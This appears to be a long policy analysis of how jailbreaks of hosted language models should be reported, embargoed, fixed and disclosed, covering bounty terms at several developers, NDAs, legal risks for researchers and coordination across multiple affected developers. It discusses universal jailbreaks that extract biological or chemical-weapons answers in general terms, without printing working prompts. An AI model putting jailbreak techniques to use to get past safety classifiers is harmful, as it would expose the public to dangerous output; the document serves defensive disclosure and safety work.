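The developer of a hosted model has a large advantage because a fix reaches every user at once. Attackers can't compare the old and new code, because they have neither, so they can only probe the model to see what it now refuses. The usual month between releasing a patch and publishing the technical details therefore has little purpose for a hosted model, at least as time for installation. However, the developer must also fix every older version it still offers and any copies that cloud companies run for it.

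*Policy Pulse* asks what a disclosure window should look like when a jailbreak affects every customer who builds on a model. Its example is a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that AISI's experts took six hours to develop. All the customers can receive the fix on the same day, along with its side effects, so their number is less of an obstacle to fixing the flaw than it seems.

A jailbreak fix can block honest requests even when it works as intended. Suppose one request in 10,000 uses the jailbreak, and a new classifier catches it but wrongly blocks 0.5% of everything else. The classifier then blocks about 50 honest requests for every attack. A software patch can break things too, but a good one needn't block any legitimate users. For a jailbreak, the developer has to report how often the fix blocks honest requests as well as how often it stops the attack.

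The fix may also block the reported wording but miss the method, as happens with software patches. After the Zero Day Initiative found it was buying several versions of supposedly fixed flaws, it cut the deadline for flaws that get around an earlier patch from 120 days to between 30 and 90, depending on severity and how much protection the patch still gave. Project Zero's 2020 policy added incomplete fixes to the original report instead of starting a new 90-day deadline. Developers could treat jailbreaks the same way. If a reworded prompt using the same method still works, the original report remains open and the original deadline should stand.

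Testing the fix takes many more tries than reproducing the jailbreak did. The table shows the highest success rate still consistent, at 95% confidence, with a test in which every try fails and the tries are independent. It also shows what that rate would mean for a persistent attacker.

| Tries in the test, all of which fail | Highest success rate still consistent with the test | Chance of at least one success if an attacker tries 100 times at that rate |
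|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | more than 99.9% |
| 100 | 3% | 95% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

A developer that tries the old prompt 20 times and gets 20 refusals has learned fairly little, because the prompt may still work occasionally. Even a 1% success rate may not stop someone who can keep trying, so the developer also needs to notice repeated attempts and close the account behind them. The developer can easily automate the test, but it also has to judge the answers, and an automated judge can miss successful jailbreaks, as FAR.AI's did.

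### Long-term problem or quick repair?

Google doesn't run a disclosure programme for jailbreaks because, in its view, they take long-term work to fix. It relies instead on feedback tools in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that a few examples can be enough to block a whole class of jailbreaks.

Both claims could be true, since Google may be talking about making a model robust in general, while Barton-Cooper and Gleave are talking about blocking reported techniques. If so, Google's point is a weak reason to refuse reports. A developer that can't solve the general problem for years can still block individual techniques, as Anthropic did with the one from Amazon's researchers.

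Google's own practice in software is a better model. Spectre and Meltdown, two families of processor flaws, were unusually hard to fix, and Google's Project Zero made exceptions to its normal disclosure deadline for them rather than deciding they were unsuitable for disclosure. A jailbreak that exploits something fundamental about language models could likewise get a longer embargo, with a set date for reviewing the embargo.

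### When should the embargo end?

The finder and the developer could agree to end the embargo once the jailbreak succeeds on fewer than, say, 1% of tries. They would have to agree on which harmful requests to use, who judges the answers and how many false alarms are acceptable. The test should include variants that the developer didn't use to build the fix. But the developer would probably run the test, and a developer that wants the finder to stay quiet has an incentive to be slow. For some jailbreaks, the success rate might never fall below the target.

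A retest by the finder is a useful check on the developer's result. She knows the method and can quickly see whether light rewording makes it work again. The developer would need to promise not to ban her account for retesting. She has biases of her own, though, because she may be impatient to publish or hope to earn another bounty from a variant. She also can't see how many honest users the fix blocks.

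A fixed date avoids the argument about whether the jailbreak is fixed. Silvanovich says Project Zero often had to contact a software maker several times about a single flaw before they agreed on this, and that the work was becoming unmanageable. The team will still track fixes, but they will no longer affect the publication date. **The case for a fixed date is stronger for jailbreaks, because there is more room to disagree about what "fixed" means.**

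A jailbreak may still work when the scheduled publication date arrives. Customers who learn of an unpatched software flaw can often protect themselves by switching off the affected feature, but publishing a working jailbreak would give its potential victims no such protection.

This also weakens the deadline as a threat. When the 90 days run out, a responsible finder won't publish a working method for getting nerve-agent instructions, and the developer knows it. The finder can still credibly threaten to announce that the developer has had the report for 90 days and that the jailbreak still works on 40% of tries, especially if an institute such as AISI has confirmed the figure. That would embarrass the developer without telling attackers how the jailbreak works.

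So the embargo doesn't have to end all at once. Project Zero already separates the existence of a flaw from its details. In 2025 it began a trial in which it announces within about a week that it has reported a flaw, without technical information. Willis (2025) was concerned about software that passes through several companies, where a fix can exist long before the company that supplies the user adopts it. A schedule for jailbreaks might look like this:

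| When | What the finder may publish |
|---|---|
| About a week after the report | That she has reported a jailbreak, to whom and on what date |
| On a fixed date, whether or not the fix works | How the developer responded, and how often the jailbreak still succeeds |
| After the success rate is below the agreed limit and her retest has failed | The class of weakness and a general account of the method |
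| Only after a separate decision | The working prompt |

The finder should skip the first announcement if the model has resisted every known attack. A fixed date 30 days out seems reasonable when a classifier can block the technique, and 90 days when the developer has to retrain the model. These numbers are judgements, since nobody has measured how long fixes take for a representative set of jailbreaks.

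Under Anthropic's deadlines for software, worse flaws become public sooner. Silvanovich objects to using severity to set deadlines at all, arguing that it doesn't change how likely attackers are to find a flaw. A more severe jailbreak should be fixed faster, but its method should also stay secret for longer, so the fix and publication need separate deadlines. If attackers are already using the jailbreak, the developer should tighten its safeguards at once, even if they block many honest users for a while, and refine them later.

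A finder who waits may lose the credit to someone who publishes first. She can protect her claim by posting a hash of her report. Anthropic does this for the flaws its models find, and its public ledger had 7,349 entries in early November. Withdrawn entries stay in the ledger and are marked as such, so Anthropic can't quietly drop its wrong guesses. A finder who posts many hashes should also keep her withdrawn entries listed and marked.

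## Reporting channels, non-disclosure agreements and legal protection

A finder who hopes to publish after an embargo should read the developer's terms before she sends anything. OpenAI could pay her $50,000 for a universal jailbreak that gets answers about biological weapons, but only if she signs a non-disclosure agreement that covers everything she finds. Google would not accept the same jailbreak in its vulnerability programme.

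### What each developer accepts

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that extracts detailed answers to a set of harmful biology questions. Accepted researchers get the questions and free access to a model with the same classifiers as Anthropic's latest one.

OpenAI ran a similar bounty for GPT-5.5 from April 2026. To win, a participant needed a single prompt that got all five biology questions answered in a new chat without triggering moderation. In July, OpenAI made the programme permanent, extended it to GPT-5.6 and doubled the reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026).

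OpenAI also has a public bounty for other safety problems, such as attacks that hijack AI agents. When it launched the bounty in March, OpenAI (2026) put jailbreaks out of scope but said it might reward some other flaws case by case, if they led directly to "user harm" and had a discrete remedy. A jailbreak for nerve-agent instructions fits this exception badly, because the likely victims aren't users and the weakness may have no discrete remedy.

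The table shows the terms as of the dates given. The entries for Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, and most of those for Anthropic's Fable 5 programme, come from Barton-Cooper and Gleave.

| Channel and date of terms | Jailbreaks accepted | Who may report | Payment | NDA | May the finder publish? | May she tell other developers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic biology bounty, March 2026 | Universal, on biological threats | Accepted applicants | Up to $35,000 | Yes | Only with consent, even after a fix | Unclear |
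| Anthropic public form, March 2026 | Universal, on biological threats | Anyone | None mentioned | None mentioned | Not stated | Not stated |
| Anthropic email, May 2026 | Any | Anyone | None mentioned | None mentioned | Not stated for jailbreaks | Not stated for jailbreaks |
| Anthropic Fable 5 programme, August 2026 | Cybersecurity, Fable 5 only | Anyone | None | No | Yes, once the timing is agreed | Yes |
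| OpenAI biology bounty, July 2026 | Universal, on biological threats | Accepted applicants | $50,000, or less for partial success | Yes | The NDA covers all findings | Unclear |
| OpenAI public safety bounty, March 2026 | None, apart from possible exceptions | Researchers who apply | Case by case | None mentioned | Not stated | Not stated |
| Google product feedback, August 2026 | Individual bad responses | Any user | None mentioned | None mentioned | Not stated | Not stated |
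| SpaceXAI email, August 2026 | "Model issues" | Anyone | None mentioned | None mentioned | Not stated | Not stated |
| Meta, August 2026 | None | – | – | – | – | – |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe both bounties as covering CBRN weapons, but the companies' terms mention only biology. A finder with a universal technique could show that it works on the biology questions, but someone whose jailbreak works only on chemical weapons questions would not qualify for either reward.

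Google's feedback tools are a poor substitute for a reporting channel. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them and found that a user can give a response a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, or fill in a form alleging that it is illegal. Neither has a place to describe the jailbreak method. Google doesn't acknowledge the thumbs-down, and it warns that it may not act on the legal form.

### Does an outsider have anywhere to go?

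Anyone can submit a universal jailbreak concerning biological threats to Anthropic through a form linked from its help page, *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026). Anthropic was also inviting jailbreak reports by email in February 2025. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's claim that outsiders have no safe way to report a CBRN jailbreak to the model's developer is therefore too strong in Anthropic's case, as the help page is dated five months before their essay.

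Their claim about safety is better supported, if safety includes protection for the finder. On the page with the form, Anthropic doesn't promise to reply, keep the finder's account open or let her publish later. The claim also seems largely right about OpenAI, whose public bounty offers outsiders only a possible exception.

Anthropic's channels are also confusing. The company gives one email address for jailbreaks in its 2025 disclosure policy and another in the May 2026 policy for its security bounty. The form, the biology bounty and the Fable 5 programme bring the number of routes to five, although one stated aim of the biology bounty is to encourage people to use "one central legitimate channel". A single page listing every route and its purpose would take Anthropic very little work.

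### Anthropic's open and closed programmes

Anthropic announced the Fable 5 programme on 30 June 2026, as it prepared to put the model back on sale after the export controls. Anyone can report a cybersecurity jailbreak through HackerOne without signing an NDA. Finders may publish once they and Anthropic have agreed on the timing, and may tell other affected developers.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between this programme and the biology bounty to outside pressure rather than the severity of the risk. The government had just forced Fable 5 off the market, so Anthropic badly needed to show that it could handle reports of cyber jailbreaks. The timing supports this explanation, but cybersecurity and biology also differ. Security researchers are used to publishing flaws, and defenders can often use what they publish. Few people can protect themselves with the details of a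 biology jailbreak, and bounty participants see sensitive test questions.

Those differences justify keeping more of the biology work secret, but they don't explain why a finder should need permission to mention a biology jailbreak years after Anthropic has fixed it.

The open programme's disadvantage is that it doesn't pay. FAR.AI puts the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol at $14,000 or more, excluding the researcher's time. The two biology rewards are at least 2.5 times that lower bound, but someone who finds an equally difficult cyber jailbreak for Fable 5 bears the whole cost herself.

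Developers pay more for some other flaws. OpenAI raised its top reward for exceptional critical flaws to nearly $172,000 in November, according to *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026). Rewards also depend on the developer's judgement. Anthropic decides at its sole discretion whether a jailbreak qualifies and uses an internal rubric to set the amount, so a researcher can't work out beforehand what a result would earn.

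### What happened to reports

SpaceXAI excludes model issues from its bounty and directs people to a safety email address instead. Barton-Cooper wrote to that address about his chemical-weapons jailbreak and received only an automated reply. His report included screenshots of several harmful responses, so it should have stood out from the vague complaints that a busy team might reasonably overlook.

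A reply doesn't guarantee a lasting fix. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) relays a complaint from a researcher who worked with staff from CERT/CC's parent institute. He had reported two Claude jailbreaks, and Anthropic marked them as resolved. Shortly before Anthropic's stock-market flotation, he tried one of them again. He says the same prompts still worked and Anthropic did not answer his further reports.

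This is only his account. If he is right, the original fix may have been inadequate, or a later model may have lacked it. A developer can catch both problems by keeping every reported prompt and running it many times against each new model. When a developer marks a report "resolved", it should also name the models it fixed and give the success rate it measured, so that the finder can tell whether a new success contradicts the claim.

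Even well-connected researchers have limited influence. FAR.AI tests models for several developers before release, and Gleave says that the companies listen to its findings but dispute how serious they are, decide alone when to update their safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act. Amazon's report on Fable 5 led to a quick fix, but only after the US government intervened, and an independent researcher can't count on that kind of help.

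These accounts can't show how often developers ignore reports, because people whose reports went smoothly have less reason to write about them, and those who signed an NDA may not be allowed to. Developers could show how often this happens by publishing how many jailbreak reports they receive, how long finders wait for a human reply, and how many reports lead to a fix. Anthropic said in June that it was creating a team to monitor its "key" submission channels around the clock, so it should soon be able to produce these figures, at least for those channels.

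### The case for and against NDAs

A non-disclosure agreement protects the public by giving researchers a legal reason to keep a jailbreak private while it still works. If a developer invites 50 researchers to attack a model, any of them could otherwise post a working method before the developer has seen it.

The developer also has its own secrets to protect. Anthropic's NDA bars participants from revealing the test questions, details of the classifiers, information about the models or the names of other participants. Publishing how a classifier works could help attackers get around it. The only reason Anthropic gives for the NDA is that it protects the programme's confidentiality, but these restrictions would be sensible in any similar programme.

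The restriction on the finder's own discoveries is harder to defend. Participants need Anthropic's express consent to disclose any jailbreak outside the programme, even after it has been resolved. They may say that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but not whether they found any jailbreaks. Anthropic, however, may share or publish their submissions indefinitely.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) has an even broader NDA, which covers all prompts, responses, findings and communications. A finder who thought OpenAI had wrongly rejected her report could not publish the correspondence to prove it.

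Such terms can hide how well a safeguard works. Suppose that ten participants find universal jailbreaks in one year and the developer fixes each within a month. Customers who knew this would see that the model was often vulnerable and that the developer responded quickly. If the developer fixed none of them, customers would need to know even more urgently. Under the NDA, they may hear nothing in either case.

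Anthropic says its 30-day deadline for publishing serious flaws in other companies' software doesn't generally cover reports it receives from outside researchers. Its biology bounty sets no date after which participants may publish without consent. A jailbreak can remain partly usable after a fix, which is a good reason to withhold the prompt for longer than 30 days but a weak reason to withhold that someone found a jailbreak or when Anthropic fixed it.

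NDAs can also leave other companies' models vulnerable. Suppose a participant finds that her jailbreak for Claude also works on Gemini and Grok. She submits it to Anthropic, which later blocks it. Under the published terms, it is unclear whether she may then tell Google and SpaceXAI. A careful researcher who asks for consent and gets no answer will stay silent, leaving both models vulnerable to a technique that Anthropic considers dangerous enough to reward. If she has also signed OpenAI's NDA, she may need permission from both Anthropic and OpenAI, since neither can waive the other's agreement.

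Anthropic could remove this uncertainty by copying a sentence from its policy for ordinary security flaws into the biology bounty's published terms, which have no equivalent. In that policy, Anthropic tells researchers that they are free to report similar flaws in other companies' services and that it will "never attempt to restrict such disclosures". Until the bounty's terms include this, someone who already has a cross-model jailbreak should tell the other affected developers before joining, or get written permission to tell them afterwards.

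Anthropic has promised to notify US officials of significant jailbreaks, but a participant has no stated right to tell them herself. If she and Anthropic disagree about whether her jailbreak is significant, officials may never hear her side.

Strict terms may also drive capable people away. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, has asked why anyone would sign an NDA to tell an organisation what is wrong with it, especially when they may not be paid. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also warn of what can happen when a company makes legal threats or breaks its commitments, citing a researcher who publicly released six flaws in Microsoft products.

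### Narrower terms

Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't want to abolish NDAs. They propose narrower ones, which the table compares with Anthropic's current terms.

| Information | Anthropic's biology bounty | Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses and full prompts | Confidential | Confidential |
| A general account of the work | Needs consent, even after a fix | Allowed after a fix or an agreed period |
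| A report to another affected developer | No stated exception | Allowed |
| A report to a government institution | No stated exception | Allowed |

This is a better balance, and Anthropic's Fable 5 programme already goes further by doing without an NDA. But the contract would need more precise terms. "A general account" could mean a sentence saying that the jailbreak exists, or a description detailed enough for a skilled attacker to rebuild it. The parties should agree in advance which of these the finder may publish, and set the latest date as a number of days.

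The exception for other developers also needs limits, because some companies that train language models may have poor security or a legal duty to pass a working prompt to their government. The NDA could name the companies and safety teams that a finder may contact without asking, and require consent for the rest.

Disclosure terms need a separate rule for rejected reports. Critics on the forum Hacker News objected that participants in OpenAI's bounty had no recourse if the company rejected their submission. If a developer rejects a jailbreak because it considers the technique harmless, it has no good reason to keep the finder silent. If it rejects the report as a duplicate, the technique may still be dangerous, and the same embargo should apply to both finders.

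Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want developers to publish their grading rubrics and let an independent expert hear appeals. A developer could overrule the expert only if its leadership signed off, and would have to include the decision in published statistics. This would help most with NDAs whose terms depend on the severity grade, because the developer could otherwise control what the finder may publish by choosing the grade.

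### Legal risks of testing

A researcher may break a developer's rules just by looking for a jailbreak, because usage policies generally prohibit attempts to get harmful output. The developer can close her account and could in principle sue her for breach of contract. Losing the account may be the more realistic threat. The company can ban her without going to court, and if she studies only that company's models, she can't continue her work without access to them.

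Laws against hacking are a less likely but more serious risk. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court decided that a police officer who took money to search a licence-plate database had not exceeded his access, because he was entitled to use the database. By the same reasoning, a customer who types an unusual prompt into a chatbot is probably not hacking it. But the court left open whether a contract can limit authorisation, and a person who opens a new account after a ban is in a weaker position.

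Since 2022 the US Department of Justice has told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. The policy doesn't stop a company from suing. It is also uncertain whether getting a model to answer a forbidden question counts as testing a security flaw.

A developer might also argue that bypassing its safeguards violates the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which prohibits people from getting around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. The argument seems weak for an ordinary jailbreak, since the user already has access to the model and changes only its answers. It would be stronger if the user broke encryption or bypassed a login.

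The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions from this rule every three years. Researchers asked for one to cover work on the trustworthiness of generative AI, but the Librarian refused it in October 2024 on the advice of the Copyright Office. The office thought the researchers' problems came mainly from companies' control over their own platforms, not from the DMCA. If that is right, an exemption would not have protected them from the account bans they feared. The next set of exemptions is due in October 2027.

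In the UK, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access a crime and, as passed, gives security researchers no public-interest defence. The security minister, Dan Jarvis, said in December 2025 that the government was looking at adding a statutory defence for them. Before relying on such a defence, a researcher should check whether Parliament has enacted it and whether it covers tests of a model's outputs, since legislators may write it with conventional software flaws in mind.

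A lawful jailbreak test can still produce illegal output. Sexual images of children are illegal to create in many countries, whatever the purpose. In the UK it is also an offence to possess, without a reasonable excuse, information likely to be useful to a terrorist. A finder can reduce the legal risk by stopping as soon as she can show that the safeguard failed and by not keeping the full answer. For the most sensitive subjects, she should get legal advice and the developer's written permission before testing.

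### What a safe harbour promises

A safe harbour deals with only some of these risks. In its security policies, Anthropic promises not to take legal action over research and disclosure that it considers in good faith and within the rules. It presumes good faith if researchers avoid unnecessary harm, don't exploit a flaw further than they need to and obey the law. They must also wait for Anthropic's written confirmation before telling the public or any third party that the flaw exists.

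**Jailbreaks don't clearly qualify for this protection.** Anthropic's 2025 disclosure policy excludes adversarial testing of its models and problems with their responses, but Anthropic still invites people to email their jailbreaks. Someone who finds a jailbreak could argue that the invitation to report implies permission to test, but this relies on a generous reading of a policy that leaves the final decision to Anthropic.

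The promise also concerns legal action and doesn't mention accounts, so Anthropic could keep it and still ban the researcher. The promise can't stop prosecutors from bringing a case or bind another developer whose model she tested with the same prompt.

Anthropic asks researchers to include any publication plans in their reports, so giving a planned date should be acceptable. But the safe harbour excludes reports that involve threats or conditions, so researchers need to word deadlines carefully. "I plan to publish a general account on 1 March" is much safer than "Pay me by 1 March or I will publish the prompt".

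Developers have reason to be cautious about promising more, because their monitoring systems can't reliably distinguish a researcher from an attacker trying the same prompts, and any attacker they catch could claim to be doing research. Requiring researchers to register first would solve this but exclude people who find a jailbreak by accident or work under a pseudonym. A developer could instead protect anyone who reports a successful jailbreak within, say, seven days and has not used or shared the harmful output. An attacker caught a month later without having reported anything could not use that excuse.

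### Liability and the unanswered report

A developer may also have legal reasons to avoid receiving reports. To win a negligence case, the victim of an attack usually has to show that the harm was foreseeable and that the developer failed to take reasonable care. A detailed jailbreak report that the developer received six months before the attack would help the victim show both. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote legal scholars who warned in 2024 that documenting a model's risks "might later help plaintiffs establish negligence".

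They suggest that this fear may explain some developers' silence. They cite OpenAI's testimony in April 2026 as evidence that companies worry about liability. OpenAI testified in support of SB 3444, a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm from frontier AI, but later retreated from that position after public criticism. Anthropic had lobbied against the bill from the start.

The testimony shows that OpenAI cared about liability, but it doesn't show that any company ignored a report because of it. OpenAI also pays people to report biology jailbreaks, which suggests that it isn't trying to avoid knowing about them. SpaceXAI's silence could equally have come from an understaffed safety team.

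Ignoring a jailbreak report would be a poor legal strategy for a company, because the finder keeps a copy and an automated reply helps to prove that the company received it. In front of a jury, an unanswered warning about chemical weapons would help a victim's lawyer much more than one that led to a fix within three weeks. The incentive to avoid such warnings is more likely to affect whether a company opens a channel for jailbreak reports at all, since it will receive fewer without one.

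Legislators could require large developers to accept jailbreak reports, so that no company could reduce its liability by refusing them. They could also let a developer cite a prompt reply and a tested fix as evidence of reasonable care. Blanket immunity for developers that run a reporting programme would go too far, because a company could then collect reports, do nothing about them and still be protected.

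## Coordinating when many developers are affected

A finder whose jailbreak works on several developers' models has to deal with each developer's terms and repair schedule. If she tells only one developer, that company can fix its model, but attackers can keep using the technique on the others. If she tells all of them, more people have to keep the secret until the slowest developer has fixed its model.

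### Whom to tell

Telling every affected developer is usually worth the added risk of a leak. Suppose ten people at each company read the report and, as in the earlier example, each has a 2% chance of leaking it in any year. The chance of a leak within 90 days is then about 5% with one company and 14% with three. But a developer that never hears of the technique can't start on a fix, and its model may stay vulnerable for as long as it is on sale.

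The finder should first check which models the technique works on, because the best-defended ones may resist it. In FAR.AI's tests, many attacks were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, but none was for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, are therefore too pessimistic about the best-defended models when they say that an attack on one system will likely succeed on another, so a report should often go to a dozen or more organisations. A company whose model already resists a technique has much less need for a working prompt, and sending it one adds another place from which the prompt could leak.

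Checking has a drawback too, because every test leaves the prompt in another company's logs. A few requests to each model will normally be enough, and she can leave the full measurement to the developers.

### Three developers and one embargo

Suppose the finder reports a jailbreak to three developers of hosted models on the same day. Developer A fixes its model in 3 days, B in 20 and C in 90. The finder could publish the method after the first fix, after the last one, or on a date she set at the start, such as day 30.

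| When she publishes the method | Days B is vulnerable to a public method | Days C is vulnerable to a public method | Expected total exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 3, after the first fix | 17 | 87 | 104 model-days |
| Day 30, a fixed date | 0 | 60 | 62 model-days |
| Day 90, after the last fix | 0 | 0 | 13 model-days |

A model-day is a day on which attackers have the method and one of the models is still vulnerable to it. The last column also accounts for the chance that attackers rediscover the method or get it from a leak before she publishes, using the earlier rate of about 10% a month.

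Publishing after the first fix is clearly the worst choice. Waiting for the last fix is the best, even with a 26% chance that attackers get the method before day 90. But the table is based on C taking 90 days whatever the finder does. If a 30-day deadline made C finish within about 40 days, it would lead to less exposure than waiting 90 days for C to finish without one.

Waiting for the last fix also gives C a veto over disclosure. If C never fixes its model, the customers of all three companies never learn that the safeguards failed. The finder can avoid this by separating the facts from the method, as she could with a single developer. On day 30 she announces that a technique worked on three models and that A and B have fixed theirs. She withholds the method until C has a fix or she decides separately whether to release it. Naming C tells people who already have the technique where it still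 works, but they could learn that by trying it.

A's quick fix could alert attackers to the flaw before C has fixed it. Software makers sometimes hold back finished patches and release them all on the same day, so that one maker's patch doesn't reveal the flaw while others are still vulnerable. Developers of hosted models have less reason to do this, since attackers can't study the patch and can only notice new refusals. If A waited for C, A's own model would stay vulnerable for another 87 days just to deny attackers that hint.

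A should therefore install its fix at once without explaining why. An announcement is the bigger danger, because a blog post about the new classifier would help attackers work out what to try on B and C. A may want to tell its customers that it beat a jailbreak in three days, so the embargo should cover publicity about the fix as well as the method.

Even if A doesn't announce its fix, anyone already using the jailbreak on A will notice that it has stopped working and may try it on B and C next. B and C should therefore treat the jailbreak as already in use and tighten their safeguards at once.

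A could also help C directly by sharing its test prompts and its approach to the classifier. If C then finished in 20 days, as B did, the finder could publish on day 20 and the expected exposure would fall from 13 model-days to about 1.3. A deadline would have to be extremely effective to reduce exposure that much.

### What developers share with each other

Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities*, a short statement from 2023, says that developers need a process for telling each other about significant risks they discover and ways to reduce them. Anthropic said it was piloting such a process with other AI labs, but it didn't name the labs or describe any results, so the statement is evidence of little more than intent.

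In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a more formal, though voluntary, agreement to share safety information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the companies in the pilot as Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They may share information about vulnerabilities (including jailbreaks), threats to their models and dangerous capabilities. A company may use information it receives from a rival only for safety and security purposes, such as improving its safeguards, testing its models or creating training data to close a known gap.

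Members of the Frontier Model Forum have shared attack material, including "jailbreak repositories", according to its February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum also says that the sharing has led to concrete improvements in safety and security at member companies, but gives no figures. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want it to publish how much the companies use the agreement. It would be particularly useful to know how many jailbreaks members have passed to one another and how many days each took to arrive. The Forum could publish both numbers without describing any techniques.

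*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found little evidence that developers share the reports they receive with competitors. This doesn't contradict the Forum, since outsiders wouldn't normally see confidential exchanges. A finder who reports a cross-model jailbreak to Anthropic can't see them either, so she has no way of knowing whether Anthropic has told Google.

The agreement also leaves out some of the companies that most need the information. The pilot includes no Chinese developers, and it doesn't include SpaceXAI, whose Grok was the cheapest to break of the four models FAR.AI tested. The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier developers. Meta accepts no jailbreak reports from outsiders, but as a Forum member it can receive the same jailbreaks from its competitors.

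For now, the finder should ask the first developer whether it will pass her report on, to which companies and by what date. If it won't commit, she should tell the other affected developers herself, unless she has signed an NDA that prevents this.

### One report for many recipients

It can be tedious for a finder to tell the other affected developers herself. Zhu and her co-authors estimate that filing a report with a dozen organisations could take a day or more. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems run by developers, government agencies and independent groups. The forms ranged from 7 fields, for one of OpenAI's, to 53, for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Only three systems let finders stay anonymous.

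Their more important finding for an embargo is that only the forms of CERT/CC and Google asked whether a flaw was already public or soon would be, although organisations that receive reports said they need to know this. If the finder has told B that she will publish on day 30, C's form may give her no obvious place to say so, so C could plan a repair that ends on day 90.

In 2025, 34 authors proposed shared infrastructure for reporting AI flaws, along with better legal protection for researchers. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) summarises the proposal, which included a Disclosure Coordination Center. Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug bounties, describes the center as a body that would send each report to everyone affected and manage the timing of disclosure.

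FLARE-AI, which some of the same people released as a demo on 1 July 2026, does the first of those jobs. It is a free online form for reporting a flaw in any AI system. The finder answers three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously and whether it involves sexual images of children. If it does, the site directs her to the proper authorities and doesn't accept the material. Otherwise, she fills in at least six more fields, and up to 30 if she has the information. She can then download the report in a standard format that other organisations' software can read, or have the site send it to recipients she chooses.

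By default, FLARE-AI doesn't keep a copy of each report, so a hacker who broke into the site wouldn't find a collection of unfixed jailbreaks. But without copies, it can't remind C of a deadline, detect that two people have reported the same technique or notify B that A has a fix, so the finder still has to manage the embargo.

The site preselects suitable recipients, which is risky for a dangerous jailbreak because they can include incident databases as well as developers, and some of those databases publish what they receive. **A finder should remove every recipient that doesn't need the method**, including any the form suggests. She could send the databases a short account after the embargo.

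FLARE-AI can also pass a report to CERT/CC, the coordination centre for software flaws. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that the report goes into VINCE, an online system for handling such cases. Staff from CERT/CC and a specialist AI security team at the university review the report and, if they think disclosure is warranted, arrange it with the affected companies. They fill the missing role of coordinator, at least for the reports they accept.

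When several companies are involved, CERT/CC puts them in one shared online space where they can talk directly, because this is faster than relaying every message through its staff. For a jailbreak, the shared space would be a good place to share the timetable and describe the general weakness. The working prompt should go separately to the people at each company who will build the fix, because one careless member of the shared space could leak it.

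At launch, FLARE-AI delivered reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. For the rest, it produced the report and a list of places to send it. The route through CERT/CC may also have changed since. SC Media's *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2026) reports that on 17 September the US cybersecurity agency CISA replaced VINCE with a system it hosts and manages itself, and told users to update their procedures. Anyone who reports a jailbreak this way should get confirmation that a person has read it.

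### The US government's clearinghouse

The US government has its own clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, but it is meant to handle the large number of ordinary software flaws that AI models are finding. President Trump ordered its creation on 2 June 2026, before the dispute over Fable 5, and the White House launched it on 14 July. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* describes its task as coordinating scans for software vulnerabilities, confirming those found and prioritizing patches.

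Axios expected the clearinghouse to triage jailbreak reports as well, and the government could still decide that it should. A jailbreak that produces exploit code would be the easiest kind to include. One that produces instructions for a nerve agent would be harder to include, since CISA has already excluded AI safety topics, including risks to human life and health, from the scope of its guide to sharing information about AI security incidents (CISA, 2025).

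Gold Eagle checks incoming reports and removes duplicates before they become cases for CISA's disclosure staff, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. A jailbreak clearinghouse would need to do the same, though duplicate jailbreaks would be harder to recognise than duplicate software flaws.

Gold Eagle's early months also show what companies will want to know before they hand over sensitive reports. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) notes that at launch the administration had not said which agency would run the clearinghouse day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. The Record says that Gold Eagle depends on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, and Mondaq's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) warned in July that Congress had authorised the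 Act's main protections only until 30 September. Participation is voluntary, and lawyers could reasonably have advised a company to wait before joining. The experts interviewed for Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) thought that the government had promised too much, though they expected some help with deciding what to patch first.

### Would an independent clearinghouse work?

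Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse for jailbreaks. The finder would send it one report. The clearinghouse would assess the severity, with outside specialists checking whether the harmful answers are accurate, and simultaneously notify all the affected developers and the relevant government bodies. An embargo would then give the developers a limited time to make repairs. Afterwards, the clearinghouse would help the finder publish, pay the finder from a fund supplied by the developers, and release statistics on how often each model was broken and how long each fix took.

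In the three-developer example, a clearinghouse would spare the finder two reports and two sets of negotiations, and it would end self-grading. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) had already suggested an independent adjudication panel for disputes about AI flaws. The clearinghouse would need to grade the jailbreak separately for each model, though, because a technique that extracts expert help from A's model may get only encyclopaedia material from C's.

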